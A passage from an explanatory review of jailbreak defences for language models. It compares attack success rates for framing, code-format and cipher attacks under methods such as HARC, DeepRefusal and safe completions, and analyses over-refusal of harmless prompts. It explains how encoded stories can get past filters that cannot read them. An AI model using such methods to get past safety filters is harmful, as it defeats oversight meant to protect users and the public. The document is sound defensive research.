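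For comparison, they trained other copies on the same data using only ordinary examples of refusals and helpful answers. The last column of this table shows refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe:

| Model and training | Repeated rewriting | Persuasion | Nested fiction | Code format | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
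| Llama, ordinary examples | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama, HARC | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 74.8% | 72.8% | 63.7% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, ordinary examples | 15.7% | 27.5% | 9.0% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen, HARC | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Training on even ordinary refusal examples protected both models against persuasion and fiction, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests. Attacks that used the code format succeeded more often after this training than before. Safety training can therefore protect against several kinds of framing without protecting against a structured format such as code.

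HARC did better on both counts, but it too reduced the success rate of code-format attacks only slightly. Chua and colleagues think this is because HARC strengthens signals that are already present, and the code prompts produced almost none. Adding preference training cut the code-format success rate further, to 6.0% on Llama and 19.0% on Qwen, but on Qwen it also raised the success rate of repeated rewriting from 14.0% to 35.0%. The researchers checked that the persona attack's activations moved towards those of plain harmful requests, but they didn't include that attack when they compared success rates.

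*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for code. Its method, DeepRefusal, randomly removes the refusal direction during training while still training the model to refuse, so the model has to learn to rebuild its refusal without the usual signal. Each layer is selected with probability p, and then each token within a selected layer is selected with probability p, so at p = 0.5 the direction is missing at a given layer and token a quarter of the time. Some training examples also begin with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which the model must learn to abandon.

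These are the results for Llama 3 8B at different removal rates:

| Removal rate p | Code-format attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 49.5% |

Most of the benefit came before the steepest rise in refusals of harmless prompts. Standard refusal training on the same model did worse than p = 0.5 on both measures, as 58.8% of code-format attacks succeeded and the model refused 39.5% of harmless prompts. In the main comparison, DeepRefusal reduced the success rate of human-written jailbreaks to 1.5% or less on all four models. It reduced the success rate of code-format attacks to 0.2% or less on three of them, but on Mistral 7B the rate fell only from 86.5% to 73.5%.

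DeepRefusal's success is hard to reconcile with the idea that code hides the harm from the model. Perhaps the models still had some information about harm that the directions in HARC didn't capture, or perhaps DeepRefusal taught three of them to refuse anything in that format. The harmless test prompts can't distinguish these explanations because they came from XSTest and a similar benchmark, but testing the models on harmless requests in the same code format could.

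Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *AttentionSwitch* that testing a model only on harmful prompts can be misleading. They trained a small add-on that strengthens or weakens the output of about a fifth of a model's attention heads without changing the model's weights. Trained on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples, the add-on raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 87.5% to 99.6% across nine attacks, six of which were absent from training. Retraining the whole model on the same examples raised the rate to 98.7%, but the retrained model accepted only 4.4% of ordinary harmless instructions, compared with 98.0% for the model with the add-on.

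With the add-on, Llama refused 13.2% of harmless but alarming prompts, up from 7.6%. The refusal rate hardly changed on three other models. The average over nine attacks doesn't show how well the add-on worked against each kind.

Training on a wider range of attacks also helps protect against unfamiliar ones, though not completely. *DARWIN* (2026) found that attacks from families missing from a defence's training succeeded 54% of the time when the training used 50 attack strategies and 26% when it used 200. The training also kept generating new attacks as the defence improved. With a fixed set of 50 strategies, the success rate ended at 49%.

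### Reasoning about policy and judging the answer

OpenAI's deliberative alignment is meant to teach a model to base refusals on a written policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Developers add the relevant policy to a prompt, and a reasoning model consults it before answering. They then remove the policy from the prompt, train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer, and follow this with reinforcement learning. Because a policy describes kinds of harm, it could in principle apply to harmful requests in any story or cipher that the model understands, as in OpenAI's published ROT13 example.

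Reasoning about policy can protect a model against other kinds of attack only if it changes the model's decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that activations at the start of a model's reasoning strongly indicate whether it will refuse, and that later reasoning often has little effect. A frame that influences those first steps could therefore still succeed. Training on policy reasoning might also improve the early decision, but the benefit would then come more from the training examples than from the reasoning itself.

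Safe completions, the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, changes what the training rewards. Yuan and colleagues argue that refusal training relies too much on the user's apparent intent. They gave an earlier model, o3, two versions of a technical question about igniting material used in fireworks. Both versions asked for the same information, but o3 answered the neutral one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

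With safe completions, the reward for an answer is

r = h × s

where h measures helpfulness and s measures safety, each from 0 to 1. A fully unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and so earn 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles and suggests a safe alternative might earn 0.6. (These scores are invented.) The model therefore has a reason to help a novelist or a chemist without giving out dangerous details, and it no longer has to decide between answering everything and refusing everything.

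Safe-completion training should weaken framing attacks, because dangerous instructions are still dangerous inside a story. The protection isn't complete, since the models that score responses also see the prompt, and a convincing frame could influence them too. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, safe completions made a model safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. The results are grouped by apparent intent, so they don't show how well the method works against personas, stories or ciphers separately.

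*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It aims to make refusals more constructive while keeping the model's existing boundary between answering and refusing. This could make refusals less frustrating for honest users, but it isn't designed to correct a boundary that framing has already shifted.

### The cost of refusing by appearance

A developer can also reduce attacks by training a model to refuse anything that looks like one. The cost of doing so may help explain why framing attacks usually succeed more often than encoded requests. The argument is an inference, and none of the experiments described so far tested it as a whole:

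1. Few people with harmless requests write them in cipher or in look-alike letters.
2. Many people with harmless requests write fiction, assign roles or describe their work.
3. Training can teach a model to refuse a request because of its form, whatever it asks for.
4. Developers want to avoid refusing harmless requests, so they correct this habit mainly in the forms that harmless users often choose.

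If all four premises hold, a model can refuse most requests written in cipher without annoying many people. It can't do the same with requests framed as stories, so it has to judge each one by its content and will sometimes be wrong.

The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Let q be the share of prompts in some format that are harmful, G the benefit of refusing a harmful one, and C the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing everything in that format is better than answering everything when

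q × G > (1 − q) × C

If G is ten times C, refusing everything is better once more than one prompt in eleven is harmful. The harmful share could easily be that high among ciphers, but this is very unlikely among stories. During training, the relevant share is the one in the training data. If the data contains harmful ciphers and no harmless ones, then q = 1, and nothing in the data discourages the model from refusing every cipher.

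The claim that harmless users rarely send encoded text is plausible for ROT13, but none of these studies measured how often they do. It is probably false for everyday transliteration, such as Arabic in Latin letters, and programmers have ordinary reasons to paste Base64 data into a chat. The argument therefore applies better to deliberate ciphers than to encoded text in general.

The evidence that legitimate users send risky-looking requests is somewhat better. Yuan and colleagues tested their models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. More than half concerned illicit wrongdoing, which also included most of the requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. But the researchers chose these prompts because they were safety-related, so the sample can't show how common professional settings or fiction are in ordinary use.

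Some models clearly refuse requests because of how they look, as Llama 3.1 does with look-alike letters. Claude v1.3 learned to do the same with a frame. Its developer may have accepted refusing some harmless requests because few people use those particular jailbreak prompts for anything harmless. That would fit the argument if the relevant format is a stock prompt and not role-play in general.

The evidence is more mixed on whether training a model to resist frames has to make it refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense training stopped nearly all attacks only when it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. HARC reduced the success rate of nested fiction to 1%, and the models trained with it refused fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest than the original models did. XSTest mostly contains short questions that only sound dangerous, so a model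 could do well on it and still refuse a long crime story or a security consultant's briefing.

Tülu 3's training also complicates the argument. It partly corrected the model's habit of refusing harmless requests even in an unusual format, though the model still refused them much more often in that format than in plain English.

Researchers could test the cost argument most directly by putting the same harmful requests, and matched harmless ones, into ciphers, personas, stories and professional settings, then comparing how often each model refuses the harmless requests in each format. The argument predicts many such refusals for ciphers that the model can read and few for stories. To test the cause, researchers could train copies of one model on data with different numbers of harmless ciphers. More harmless examples should make the model less likely to refuse ciphers in general, and might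 also make harmful ciphers succeed more often. If the number of examples made no difference, that would be evidence against the argument.

### Filters that read less than the model

Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model, which they call **safety-capability parity**. This also applies to the filters that companies run outside the model. A filter that can't decode Base64 can't recognise a harmful request or answer written in it.

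Encoded requests can therefore matter for a deployed product even when the model refuses most of them. Suppose a filter stops 90% of harmful requests framed as stories but none written in cipher, and the model answers 20% of the stories it receives and 2% of the ciphers. The product then answers 2% of the harmful stories (0.1 × 0.2) and 2% of the ciphers (1 × 0.02). The whole system is equally vulnerable to both, although the model alone is ten times as vulnerable to stories.

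An attacker could also write the story in cipher. If the filter can't read it, but the model decodes it and responds as it would to an ordinary story, the attack succeeds 20% of the time (also an invented figure). This would help explain why red-teamers still use ciphers against deployed models.

Disguised text can also cause problems during training. Wei and colleagues point out that even skilled human labellers may struggle with it unless they have help. A labeller or automated grader that can't read an encoded answer may reward a harmful one or penalise a safe one. This can also affect safe-completion training, because the safety score depends on how well the grader understands the answer.

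A weak filter could block whatever it can't read. Few harmless users may write in cipher, but this rule could also block people who write in less common languages or transliterate their own. It wouldn't stop requests framed as stories, which even a weak filter can read. For those, the filter has the same problem as the model: judging whether the answer would help someone cause harm.
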